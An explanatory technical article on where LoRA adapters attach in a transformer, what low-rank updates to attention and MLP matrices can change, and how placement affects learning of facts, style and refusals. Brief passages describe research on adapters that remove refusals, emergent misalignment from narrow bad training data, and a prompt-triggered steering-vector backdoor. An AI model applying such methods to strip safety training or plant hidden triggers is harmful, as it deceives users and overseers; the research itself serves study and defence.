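# Which network components an adapter modifies and which behaviors that lets it change

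## What is an adapter, and which parts of a language model can it change?

An adapter is a small set of trainable weights that a developer adds to a language model while the model's original weights stay frozen. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft proposed it in *LoRA* (2021) to avoid the expense of retraining all 175 billion weights of GPT-3 for every new task. People have since used adapters to make a model write in a particular user's voice, to add or remove refusals, and to build deliberately misaligned models for safety research.

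Anyone who trains an adapter has to choose which of the model's weight matrices to adapt and how large to make the adapter. Most of those matrices are in attention or MLP layers, which have different functions, so some behaviors may be easier to change through one than the other. The choice also matters for safety. When a tiny adapter undoes a model's safety training, whether we can conclude that the training was shallow depends on which parts of the model the adapter can change and by how much.

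### One token's path through the model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion weights that many adapter experiments use, the vector has 4,096 entries. It passes through 32 blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. (Papers usually call the whole block a layer as well, so "layer 8" normally means both parts of one block.)

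Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result to it rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays there for all later layers to use unless one of them removes it, so an adapter on a single early matrix can affect everything downstream of it.

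Take the text "The capital of France is" and follow the last token, "is". At the start its vector contains nothing about France. The attention layer brings that information over, using four matrices known as the attention projections. The query matrix (Q) multiplies the vector at "is", and the key matrix (K) multiplies the vectors at "is" and at every earlier token. How well a query matches each key sets how much weight each token gets. The value matrix (V) extracts the content to copy from those tokens, and the output matrix (O) turns the weighted sum into something the model can add to the residual stream at "is". For one attention head, the output at position i is

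Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where the weights aᵢⱼ come from comparing W_Q xᵢ with W_K xⱼ. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves of this are separable. Q and K determine where information comes from. V and O determine what arrives.

The MLP layer then works on the vector at "is" alone, with no access to other tokens. In current models it usually has three matrices, gate, up and down:

MLP(x) = W_down [ SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x ]

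In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate and up matrices each expand the 4,096 entries to 14,336. SiLU(z) is z multiplied by the sigmoid of z, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each entry of the gate's output scales the matching entry of the up matrix's output. The down matrix brings the result back to 4,096 entries. This design is called SwiGLU and comes from *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020). *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU. Older MLPs had two matrices instead of three.

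Many researchers think the MLP layers hold most of a model's stored associations, such as the one between France and Paris, and that attention mainly moves information between tokens. If so, an adapter confined to attention should be poor at adding new facts but might be good at changing tone.

### What LoRA adds to a matrix

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

W stays frozen. If W takes d_in numbers and returns d_out, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, where r is the rank. The product BA has the same shape as W but is a sum of r pieces. Each piece takes the dot product of the input and one row of A, multiplies the matching column of B by the result, and adds that to the output. The update can therefore use at most r independent directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 trainable parameters, compared with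 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

Before training, A contains random numbers and B contains zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the original. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the training signal for each matrix depends on the other. With a random A, B can change at the first step, and changes to A begin to matter as B grows. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* notes that, as a side effect, the effective learning rate rises during training.

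The constant α sets the strength of the update, which is multiplied by α/r. Dividing by the rank r keeps the best learning rate roughly the same across ranks. Thinking Machines, an AI company, fixed α at 32 in its experiments, while *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) set α to twice the rank. At rank 256, the multiplier is 0.125 in the first case and 2 in the second. Two rank-256 adapters may therefore be hard to compare unless their papers also report α and the learning rate.

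After training, a developer can merge the adapter by computing W′ and storing it in place of W. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original, and subtracting the update restores the old weights. An earlier type of adapter inserted extra layers into the network, which Hu and colleagues found slowed GPT-2 medium by 20 to 30% when it processed one short input at a time. Unmerged LoRA adapters have the advantage of being small. A rank-4 adapter on the query and value matrices of GPT-3 took up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model.

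Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights with no rank limit. Hu and colleagues point out that LoRA could, in principle, express roughly the same changes if applied to every matrix at full rank. At the ranks people use in practice, LoRA's rank limit also caps how much new information an adapter can store. Thinking Machines estimates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds as much computation per training pass as full fine-tuning, because it skips computing updates for the frozen matrices. In their tests, LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and they have no adequate theory of why. An experiment that uses the same learning rate for both methods will therefore handicap at least one of them.

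### Target modules and what they cost

The matrices that receive an adapter are called its target modules. Sebastian Raschka, who writes guides to training language models, describes the usual options as the query and value matrices only, all four attention matrices, or all seven matrices in each block. Developers normally leave the token embeddings and the final output matrix frozen, except when they add new vocabulary or adapt the model to a language it handles poorly.

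In software, these choices are settings. PyTorch's *lora_llama3_8b*, a function that builds a Llama model with adapters, takes a list of attention projections and has separate switches for the MLP layers and the output matrix, both off by default. This default goes back to Hu and colleagues, who adapted only attention matrices and froze the MLPs "for simplicity and parameter-efficiency", leaving them to future work. Much later work copied that choice, so published experiments often use attention-only adapters out of habit rather than because anyone compared the alternatives. Later comparisons have often found that adapters on the MLP layers learn better.

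*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, gives the dimensions needed to compare the sizes of the two groups in the 8B model. The model has 32 query heads but only 8 key and value heads, so K and V each produce 1,024 numbers, while Q produces 4,096. An adapter of rank r on a matrix has r(d_in + d_out) parameters, which gives the following counts for each block.

| Matrix | Inputs → outputs | Weights | Adapter parameters per unit of rank |
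|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 4,096 → 4,096 | 16.8 million | 8,192 |
| K | 4,096 → 1,024 | 4.2 million | 5,120 |
| V | 4,096 → 1,024 | 4.2 million | 5,120 |
| O | 4,096 → 4,096 | 16.8 million | 8,192 |
| Gate | 4,096 → 14,336 | 58.7 million | 18,432 |
| Up | 4,096 → 14,336 | 58.7 million | 18,432 |
| Down | 14,336 → 4,096 | 58.7 million | 18,432 |

Across the model's 32 blocks, attention holds about 1.34 billion weights and the MLPs hold 5.64 billion. Nearly all of the remaining billion or so are in the embedding and output matrices. Each unit of rank adds about 0.85 million adapter parameters in attention and 1.77 million in the MLPs, or 2.62 million for both together. The Hugging Face model card for *VIPER*, a rank-32 adapter that a user trained on this model to process software-vulnerability records, lists 83,886,080 trainable parameters, exactly 32 times the unrounded sum.

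At rank 256, these counts give 0.22 billion parameters for attention and 0.45 billion for the MLPs. The Thinking Machines article lists slightly more, 0.25 and 0.49 billion. The difference is too large to be rounding, but an additional adapter on the model's output matrix would account for it almost exactly, although the article does not mention one.

### Why equal rank is not a fair comparison

Suppose someone trains an attention-only adapter and an MLP-only adapter on this model, both at rank 16, and the MLP adapter does better. It also has 2.08 times as many parameters, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the better result comes from the adapter's placement or its size.

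The standard remedy is to adjust the ranks so that the parameter counts roughly match. Thinking Machines compared attention at rank 256 with MLPs at rank 128, which by the counts above is 218 million parameters against 226 million. Hu and colleagues did the same within attention, using rank 8 for one type of matrix and rank 4 for two, which kept the total at 18 million parameters. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't equalize everything. In the Thinking Machines comparison, the attention adapter has twice as many directions in each matrix as the MLP adapter, and if α is fixed, its multiplier is half as large.

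Some of the most relevant experiments use no adapter, so they have no rank to adjust. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained either the attention weights or the MLP weights directly. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied one group or the other from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. In a model shaped like Llama-3.1-8B, the MLPs have 4.2 times as many weights as attention. A result favoring the MLPs therefore calls for some caution, and one favoring attention would be more impressive than it looks because attention has fewer weights.

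### Facts, style, refusals and values

"Changing a model's behavior" covers several things that researchers measure in quite different ways.

A fact here is a specific piece of information, such as the answer to "What is the capital of France?" Kaplan and colleagues take such questions from a Wikipedia-based set and, before training, ask the model each one using several different prompts. They count a fact as known if the model always answers correctly and unknown if it never does, and they discard the rest. They then train the model on 8,000 facts of each kind. They measure learning by its accuracy on the formerly unknown facts, and forgetting by its accuracy on known facts kept out of training. The known facts in the training set serve as a control, because a high score on them means only that the model has learned the question-and-answer format.

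Style means the tone, vocabulary and format of the writing, as when a model continues a story the way a particular author would. Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, trained a separate attention-only adapter for each user and measured style in two ways. The first was the probability that the model assigned to text the user had written but that was not in the training data. On the small model Qwen3-4B, this rose by 0.473 nats per token, so the model gave each actual next token about 1.6 times its former probability, on a geometric average. The second was a blind vote by judge models between the adapter's text and text from a system that looked up the user's history instead. The vote seems less reliable, since Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 preferred the adapter's text in 59.8% of 750 pairs and Amazon's Nova Premier preferred it in only 45.9%.

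Deng's study also shows why facts and style need separate scores. When asked about something the user had never mentioned, models with these adapters correctly said so only 8.7% of the time, compared with 9.7% for models without an adapter. A single "personalization" score would have hidden the fact that training on a user's history did not improve this skill.

A refusal is an explicit rejection of a request because the model judges it harmful or unethical, for example declining to explain how to build a bomb. Zong and colleagues count how many harmful prompts a model refuses and how many harmless ones it refuses by mistake. Such a mistake is called over-refusal, for example declining to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Some test sets, such as AdvBench, contain only harmful prompts, and OR-Bench contains only harmless ones, so a result on either alone is weak evidence of whether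 a model can tell them apart. A model may also give a safe but useless answer without refusing. Zong and colleagues read all the answers by hand and used the safe non-refusals only to break ties.

Values are dispositions that show in choices across many situations, including ones unlike the training data. The main example in adapter research is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model behave badly in general. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a typical test, in which the model answers 56 open-ended questions many times each, GPT-4o scores the answers, and those with an alignment score below 30 count as misaligned. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) instead tests choices, measuring a bias toward harmless tasks in how a model fills in a coin flip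 on the user's side of a conversation. On Llama-3.1-8B, adapters trained on extreme-sports and financial advice reversed the bias and one trained on bad medical advice erased it, though the training data contained no choices of this kind.

A model's values can change without much change in its refusals, although both concern harm. In experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment consists mostly of harmful answers to harmless questions, while the model handles harmful questions largely as before. A test that only counts refusals could miss the change completely.

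## What can a low-rank update to each weight matrix do in principle?

For an input z, a rank-1 adapter adds b(a·z) to a weight matrix's output, where a is the single row of A and b is the single column of B multiplied by α/r. The formula is the same for all seven matrices in a block, but their outputs go to different parts of the model, so the same update can have different effects.

### One direction at each matrix

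The O and down matrices are the simplest cases because their outputs go straight into the residual stream. A rank-1 update to either one adds a multiple of the fixed vector b to the stream. For O, the multiple depends on what the attention heads have copied from other tokens. For down, it depends on the activations of the MLP's neurons (14,336 in Llama-3.1-8B), which the gate and up matrices jointly produce. The vector a can single out a few of these neurons, so the adapter adds b only when they are active.

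An update to Q changes the query at token i by b(a·xᵢ), where xᵢ is the vector at that token. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of the head's width d. The score between token i and an earlier token j therefore changes by

(a·xᵢ)(b·kⱼ)/√d

where kⱼ is the key at token j. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, and it ignores any amount added equally to every score. As Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik showed in *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) for fixed vectors added to queries, only the differences in b·kⱼ between tokens have any effect. An update to Q can shift a head's attention toward some tokens and away from others, but it can't change what the head copies from any of them.

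An update to K changes the same score by (qᵢ·b)(a·xⱼ)/√d, where qᵢ is the query. The size of the change now depends on the earlier token through a·xⱼ, so the adapter can make later tokens attend more to tokens of a certain kind, such as negations.

At V, the update changes the content. Write wᵢⱼ for the weight that token i gives to token j. The output of one head at token i then changes by

W_O b Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (a·xⱼ)

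A rank-1 update baᵀ to V makes each attention head add a fixed vector, W_O b, to the residual stream, multiplied by a weighted average of a·xⱼ over the tokens the head attends to. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads in each block, each with its own attention weights and its own slice of O. A rank-1 update to V can therefore add up to 32 different directions to the stream, while a rank-1 update to O can add only one.

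In the MLP, each neuron's activation is SiLU(g) × u, where g comes from the gate matrix and u from the up matrix. A neuron with g = −3 and u = 1 is nearly off, with an activation of −0.14. If an update to the gate matrix adds 5 to g, the activation becomes 1.76. Since b has one entry per neuron, a rank-1 update to the gate matrix can turn thousands of neurons up and thousands of others down, changing each neuron's g in proportion to a·x. An update to the up matrix changes u instead, which has little effect on any neuron whose SiLU(g) is near zero.

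### Adapters that act like a constant vector

LoRA has no constant term, but it can approximate one. The inputs to a matrix usually have a component that nearly all tokens share, and if a lines up with that component, a·z hardly varies across tokens. The effect on the model depends on which matrix is adapted.

| Matrix | Effect if a·z is the same at every token |
|---|---|
| O, down | Adds the same vector to the residual stream everywhere |
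| V | Also adds the same vector everywhere, because attention weights sum to 1 |
| Q | Gives each head a fixed preference for certain keys |
| K | Has no effect, because all the scores in a row shift equally |
| Gate | Shifts each neuron's gate by a fixed amount |
| Up | Adds a fixed amount to u, which counts only where the gate is open |

The entry for K doesn't fully hold for Llama and most other current models. They rotate queries and keys according to their positions before comparing them, so a constant added to every key still changes the scores somewhat, depending on the distance between tokens.

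A steering vector is a fixed vector added to the residual stream to change a model's behavior. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that trained adapters can have much the same effect as adding a steering vector. Out-of-context reasoning tasks test whether a model can state or use something that its training data only imply. For example, the researchers trained a model on distances between "City 12345" and other cities, then asked it which city this was. In another task, the model learned to pick the riskier of two options and then had to describe its own attitude to risk.

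The team put a rank-64 adapter on a single down matrix of Google's Gemma 3 12B. They recorded the vector that the adapter added at 40 token positions, 20 in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. On the three tasks without a backdoor, nearly every pair of these vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was using only about one of its 64 available directions.

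Cosine similarity ignores length, so this doesn't show that the strength was constant too. To test that, Wang and colleagues replaced the adapter with a fixed vector extracted from it. On a task about identifying a hidden numerical function, the fixed vector reproduced much of the adapter's effect in early layers, though less reliably. Steering vectors they trained from scratch matched or outperformed the adapters on all three tasks. For the city and function tasks, however, the researchers added these vectors only at the code names, a condition that an adapter would have had to learn.

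The direction isn't unique either. When the team retrained vectors for the same function from different random seeds, the vectors had fairly low cosine similarity with one another. A model may have many directions that produce the same behavior, so we can't conclude from finding one that the behavior has a single location.

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), constant steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning improved math performance about as much as full fine-tuning for nearly all combinations of model and dataset. LoRA closed the remaining gap in most cases, presumably because its effect can depend on the input.

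Some adapters rely heavily on that dependence. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained rank-1 adapters on all seven matrices in every block of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek R1. The adapters recovered 73 to 90% of the improvement that full fine-tuning gave on three reasoning benchmarks. With rank 1, each adapted matrix has a single value of a·z at each token, so the researchers could look at where each value was large. One signal responded consistently to the word "Wait" and another to single-letter variables in mathematics. The signals had clear interpretations about as often as ordinary MLP neurons did.

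Ward and colleagues got inconclusive results when they used the adapters' directions as steering vectors, even at more than 50 times the normal strength. One would expect this if much of the information lies in when an adapter adds its direction. So "LoRA is a steering vector" describes some adapters, mostly ones that shift a general disposition or attach an existing concept to a name, but not necessarily all of them.

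### Why n facts can need rank n and a refusal only rank 1

Suppose a matrix has to learn three facts. Each fact consists of an input vector, or key, and the change that the matrix's output needs for that key:

| Key | Required change in output |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (0, 0, 1) | (3, 0, 1) |

A rank-1 update can produce only multiples of b. With a = (1, 0, 0) and b = (1, 2, 0), it gets the first fact right but not the other two. A rank-2 update can produce any change within a plane, which is enough for two facts, but the third change lies outside that plane, so fitting all three requires rank 3. In general, if the columns of K are the n keys and the columns of D are the n required changes, the update ΔW must satisfy ΔW K = D. The rank of a product can't exceed the rank of either factor, so the rank of ΔW must be at least the rank of D, which is n when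 the changes are linearly independent.

An update can have a lower rank than the number of outputs it changes, even when the new outputs are linearly independent. Suppose a matrix maps three countries to linearly independent vectors for Paris, Tokyo and Nairobi, and training shifts each capital to the next country, with the last moving to the first. The new outputs are the same three vectors in a different order, so they are still independent. But the three changes sum to zero, so a rank-2 update is enough.

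Suppose the same three keys now represent harmful requests, and the goal is to push all of them toward one "decline" direction, (0, 0, 5). The rank-1 update with a = (1, 1, 1) and b = (0, 0, 5) does this exactly. It would work equally well for a million harmful requests if a·z were about 1 for each.

The update could also push harmless requests toward refusal. A harmless request at (1, −1, 0) has a·z = 0, so the update doesn't affect it. But one at (1, 0, 1) has a·z = 2, so the update pushes it toward refusal twice as hard as the harmful ones. Rank 1 is therefore enough only if a single direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and experiments on refusal suggest that chat models come close to this. The model must also already have later layers that turn the "decline" direction into a refusal, because the adapter only supplies the push in that direction.

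### How nonlinearity and depth loosen the bound

The bound concerns a single linear map that must hit each output exactly. A language model is more forgiving, since it answers correctly whenever the right token gets the highest score. The MLP's nonlinearity loosens the bound further. A rank-1 update to the up matrix changes the MLP's output by

(a·x) W_down [ SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ b ]

Suppose each of the three keys opens the gate of a different neuron, and a·x = 1 for all three. For each key, the update then changes the output along that neuron's column of the down matrix, so a rank-1 update produces three independent changes. These columns are frozen, so training can choose how strongly to use each one, through the entries of b, but can't change its direction. If the three facts need directions that the existing neurons don't provide, this update can't store them.

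Depth also helps, because rank-r updates to every layer in a chain of L purely linear layers can change the overall map by rank L × r. Similarly, Q and K affect an attention head's scores only through their product, so rank-r updates to both can change that product by rank 2r. Updates to V and O can change their product in the same way.

*The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, adapters can make one transformer compute exactly the same function as another of the same dimensions. The required rank is half of a measure of how far apart the two models' matrices are, so it is still very high for two unrelated models. The proof uses adapters on all four attention projections in every block, on one MLP matrix in the last block and on the output matrix, and it also changes the MLPs' constant terms. It shows that suitable adapters exist but does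 not establish whether ordinary training would find them.

In practice, an adapter's rank doesn't directly limit how many facts it can hold. The number of trainable parameters is a better guide to that limit, but measuring it takes experiments. The rank example still helps explain why some behaviors need far fewer separate changes than others, since a thousand refusals can share one change but a thousand unrelated facts each need their own.

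### The trained matrix is not where the whole effect arises

An adapter's effect can grow with depth because later layers respond to whatever it adds to the residual stream. Prasanth K compared the residual stream with and without attention-only adapters in Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer model. With rank-4 adapters, the average size of the difference grew from 18 at layer 5 to 321 at layer 38. The results were similar at rank 32, with 22 and 331. Prasanth K equates the difference with BAx, the output of one adapter, but by layer 38 it also includes the effects of all the earlier adapters and the frozen layers' responses to them. Residual streams generally grow in magnitude with depth even without adapters, so some of the 18-fold increase is probably unrelated to the adapters.

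The paper also notes that the difference varied in every dimension of the stream, and infers that it was not confined to a small subspace. This is weak evidence, because a single vector with no zero entries, added at varying strength, would also produce variation in every dimension. The nonlinear processing between layers is the stronger reason to expect the difference to span many directions.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how later layers use a fixed vector that turns refusals on or off in three chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. At each step, they ran the model without the vector, stored some of its internal results, and forced the steered model to use them instead. Freezing all the attention scores this way removed 8.8% of the steering effect on average, while freezing the vectors that V produces removed 64%. In a separate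 test, subtracting the steering vector from the inputs to the MLPs removed 45%. These figures overlap and shouldn't be added up, but the effect ran mostly through the MLPs and the content that attention heads copy through V, and depended little on changes in where the heads attended.

Wang and colleagues trained a steering vector to make a model choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They added the vector to the last token whether or not the trigger was there, and the model still behaved differently in the two cases on new examples of the training task. When they restored the last token's original queries in all layers, the backdoor stopped working. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes the queries so that they match keys at the trigger, and attention then retrieves information that favors risk. If that's right, an update to an O or down matrix can produce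 its effect through the attention scores of later layers, without any adapter on Q or K.

Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, measured the same kind of spread for adapters. They trained rank-8 adapters on Q, K and V in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with 24 blocks, using four datasets of instructions, code and dialogue. They then disrupted the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time and recorded how much the probability of the model's most likely next token changed. MLP layers accounted for 58.4% of the total change, although no MLP matrix had an adapter. The MLP share was between 57.3% and 59.5% on all four datasets.

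The 58.4% seems to reflect mainly how much this model relies on its MLPs in general. In reference measurements without any adapter, the MLP share was already between 56.2% and 60.0% on the three datasets reported. A second experiment in the same paper is more informative because it isolates the changes the adapters caused, by replacing a layer's output with the output from a run with the adapters switched off. In this experiment, the MLP share rose to between 62.4% and 63.8%, about 4 to 6 percentage points above the reference.

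This is decent evidence that MLP layers carry a good part of the effect of attention adapters, at least in one very small model. It can't show that training the MLPs would work better, because Zuo and colleagues trained no MLP adapters here. The measure also uses absolute changes in probability, so two layers that push the answer in opposite directions both add to the total. More generally, an experiment that trains only attention shows what attention adapters can achieve with the help of the whole frozen model, but it provides little evidence about where the resulting behavior is computed.

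### Does a small rank budget go further at V and O?

Lu and Yang (2026), in *HyperMLP*, argue that it does. They treat an attention head as a two-layer network. The first layer, made from Q and K, computes a score for each earlier token, and the second, made from V and O, turns the weighted tokens into an output. For any network of the form

f(x) = x + σ(xW₁)W₂

they prove that a W₂ of rank r confines everything the network adds to x to a fixed space of at most r dimensions. A W₁ of rank r has another consequence. The network can then add vectors in many directions, but what it adds depends on only r numbers computed from x.

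A rank-r adapter update on the V and O side can give a head up to r new directions to add to the residual stream. An update on the Q and K side only lets the head mix existing content in new proportions, and when r is small, the head can base those proportions on only a few features of the input. Lu and Yang think it's usually harder to redirect attention usefully across many different contexts than to adjust what the head adds.

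The theorems don't establish this last step. They describe two different limits, and which one matters more depends on the task. If a model already has the right information in its context but attends to the wrong token, new output directions help little. The derivation also covers only a single head. With many heads, a rank-1 update to V can add more than one direction, which if anything strengthens the case for V.

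The available measurements favor V, but not conclusively. When Zuo and colleagues switched off their adapters one type at a time, V accounted for about 46% of the effect within attention, and Q and K for about 27% each, or more than half together. V had the largest effect even though its adapter was smaller than Q's, since V's output is narrower in this family of models.

Lu and Yang's own experiments gave mixed results. They trained small language models from scratch, shrinking either the Q and K matrices or the V and O matrices to save the same number of parameters. With standard softmax attention, shrinking V and O gave a higher loss (3.138) than shrinking Q and K (3.104). With an alternative to softmax, shrinking Q and K gave the higher loss (3.176 compared with 3.132). Neither result bears directly on LoRA, because shrinking a matrix before training isn't the same as adding an adapter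 afterward.

Updates on the Q side can change behavior. Luo and colleagues made models more truthful by adding fixed vectors to queries alone, which can work only by redirecting attention. The vectors also worsened performance on reasoning tasks, because they drew attention away from tokens the model needed. When the team removed the parts of the vectors that affected attention most, reasoning recovered but most of the gain in truthfulness disappeared. A more selective method, which protected only the attention going to the most heavily used tokens, kept over 95% of the steering effect and reduced the damage by a factor of five to seven. An ordinary adapter on Q or K has no such protection unless training happens to penalize the damage.

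## Do adapters learn better in the MLP layers than in the attention layers?

In ordinary transformers, adapters on the MLP layers usually learn more than adapters on the attention layers alone. The best-controlled comparison found this even when both adapters had about the same number of parameters. But two 2026 studies found a tie or a slight advantage for attention. In one of them, a single adapter in an early MLP layer did better on average than adapters on every matrix.

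### How the standard advice changed

Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention layers in 2021, perhaps partly because of a software bug. *A Note on LoRA* (Fomenko, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Microsoft team got inconsistent results from MLP adapters at first and lost interest in them. Several months after publishing LoRA, the team found and fixed a bug in its MLP code. MLP adapters then worked well and often added to the gains from attention adapters. The team still suggests starting with attention when memory is short, but it bases this advice on running LoRA in products, and the note contains no new experiments.

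In *QLoRA*, an early challenge to attention-only adapters, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B on Alpaca, a set of instructions with sample answers, and scored the model by how closely its text overlapped with reference answers. Adapters matched full fine-tuning when they were on all the matrices in every block, but not when they were only on Q and V, the usual choice at the time. Raising the rank made no difference, so the team concluded that the number of matrices with adapters mattered most. Extra adapters also use little memory. For a model with 7 billion weights, a typical set took up 26 megabytes, compared with about 5,000 for the compressed model.

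In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on about 110,000 programming exercises, with adapters on attention, on the MLPs or on both, at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They tested the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with automatic checks. Attention-only adapters did worst, and most of the gain from adapting both came from the MLPs. Thinking Machines later cited this as a case where adapting attention added nothing to MLP-only training. Biderman and colleagues were more cautious and still recommend adapting all seven matrices if memory allows.

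Biderman and colleagues also found that rank mattered as long as α rose with it. They think Dettmers and colleagues missed the benefit of higher ranks by keeping α fixed. This weakens the earlier argument that coverage matters and size doesn't. The 2024 comparison also gave the MLP adapters about 1.4 times as many parameters as the attention adapters, because it used the same rank for both.

### A comparison at equal size

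In September 2025, John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines published experiments that accounted for both size and tuning. They trained each combination of placement and rank at a range of learning rates and compared the best result from each. They measured log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the actual next token. Log loss uses every token in the data, so it is less noisy than counting correct answers on a benchmark.

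On Llama-3.1-8B, an attention-only adapter at rank 256 (0.25 billion parameters) had a higher loss than an MLP-only adapter at rank 128 (0.24 billion). The article calls this gap significant but shows its size only in charts. Adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters did not improve results further.

The parameter counts suggest that every condition also included an adapter on the model's output matrix. If so, the "attention-only" adapter performed worse even though it was also trained with some parameters outside the attention layers.

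Thinking Machines repeated the comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its blocks has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router chooses eight of them for each token. The team gave every expert its own adapter, with one eighth of the nominal rank. Attention-only training again performed worse. This result is weaker evidence about placement, because at the same nominal rank the experts' adapters have far more parameters in total than the attention adapters.

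Attention-only adapters also did worse when the team trained on a small set of reasoning examples and when it used reinforcement learning on math problems. A lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the reinforcement learning result. This kind of training provides roughly one bit of information per answer, indicating whether it was right, so even a very small adapter can store everything there is to learn.

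### The gradient-kernel explanation

Thinking Machines suggests a possible reason, based on work by Malladi and colleagues from 2022. Write gᵢ for the gradient of the log probability of token i, which lists how strongly each trainable weight affects that probability. A small training step on token j changes the weights by η gⱼ, where η is the learning rate. It therefore changes the log probability of token i by about

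η gᵢ · gⱼ

The dot products K(i, j) = gᵢ · gⱼ for all pairs of tokens make up the empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK. As long as the weights change little, the kernel describes how training on any one token affects the model's predictions of all the others.

A dot product is a sum over weights, so K splits into a part from attention and a part from the MLPs. The MLPs hold about four fifths of the block weights in Llama-3.1-8B and will usually contribute more to the sum.

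Adapters on all layers have roughly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. At the start of training, when B is zero, only B receives a gradient, equal to the full matrix's gradient multiplied by the random matrix A. Random projections like this approximately preserve dot products, up to a constant factor. If the kernels match, the two methods should learn the same things in the same order, at least early on.

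An attention-only adapter lacks the MLP part of the kernel. Suppose a training step on one example improves a second example by 5 units, 1 through attention and 4 through the MLPs. The same step improves a third example by 3 units, 2 through attention and 1 through the MLPs. Full fine-tuning helps the second example more, but an attention-only adapter helps the third example twice as much as the second. A higher learning rate multiplies both effects by the same factor, so it can't restore the relative improvements of full fine-tuning. A higher rank can't restore them either, because it only makes the adapter reproduce the attention part more accurately.

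This would explain why the larger attention adapter didn't catch up, and why MLP-only training, which keeps most of the kernel, did about as well as training everything. But it only explains why attention-only training should differ from full fine-tuning, and a different kernel might be better for some tasks. The argument also applies to small changes under plain gradient descent, while the experiments used Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient separately. Thinking Machines did not report measuring the kernel, so the claim that the largest layers dominate it rests on those layers' parameter count.

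### Attention's four matrices are not equally useful

"Attention-only" covers matrices with quite different functions, and some of them seem to be better places for an adapter than others. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2025), in *PLoP*, proposed choosing matrices with a score that requires no training. For a weight matrix W and an input z from the training data, the score is

‖Wz‖ / ‖Wz̃‖

where z̃ is a random vector of the same length as z. Training tends to align a matrix with the inputs it often sees, which makes its outputs larger than they would be for random inputs. A score near 1 means that the matrix responds to the data about as strongly as to noise. Hayou and colleagues take this as a sign that it has the most left to learn, so they average the scores for each type of matrix and adapt the types with the lowest.

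On math problems, the scores for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct were 2.63 for K, 2.58 for Q, 1.40 for gate, 1.11 for up, 1.05 for down, 0.97 for V and 0.90 for O. The method therefore selected the three with the lowest scores, O, V and down. It selected the same three for Qwen3-1.7B, but down, up and V for Qwen3-0.6B, and up, V and O for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The scores also varied with the subject of the data, although their order was broadly the same in models of the same family.

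To test the method, the team trained two Qwen3 models on math problems and answers. They tried five learning rates for each adapter placement and reported the best accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems.

| Adapted matrices | Qwen3-0.6B: parameters | Accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B: parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLoP's choice | 21.8 million | 63.8% | 43.9 million | 75.4% |
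| Gate, up, down | 22.0 million | 63.3% | 44.0 million | 75.0% |
| All seven | 40.4 million | 62.4% | 69.7 million | 73.9% |
| Q, K, gate (the highest scores) | 16.5 million | 60.6% | 27.5 million | 74.6% |
| Q, K, V | 12.8 million | 58.6% | 18.4 million | 69.5% |

PLoP beats plain MLP adapters by about half a point, or roughly six of the benchmark's 1,319 test problems, which could easily be chance. The adapter on Q, K and V trails by about ten times as much, partly because it had the fewest parameters. It also left out O.

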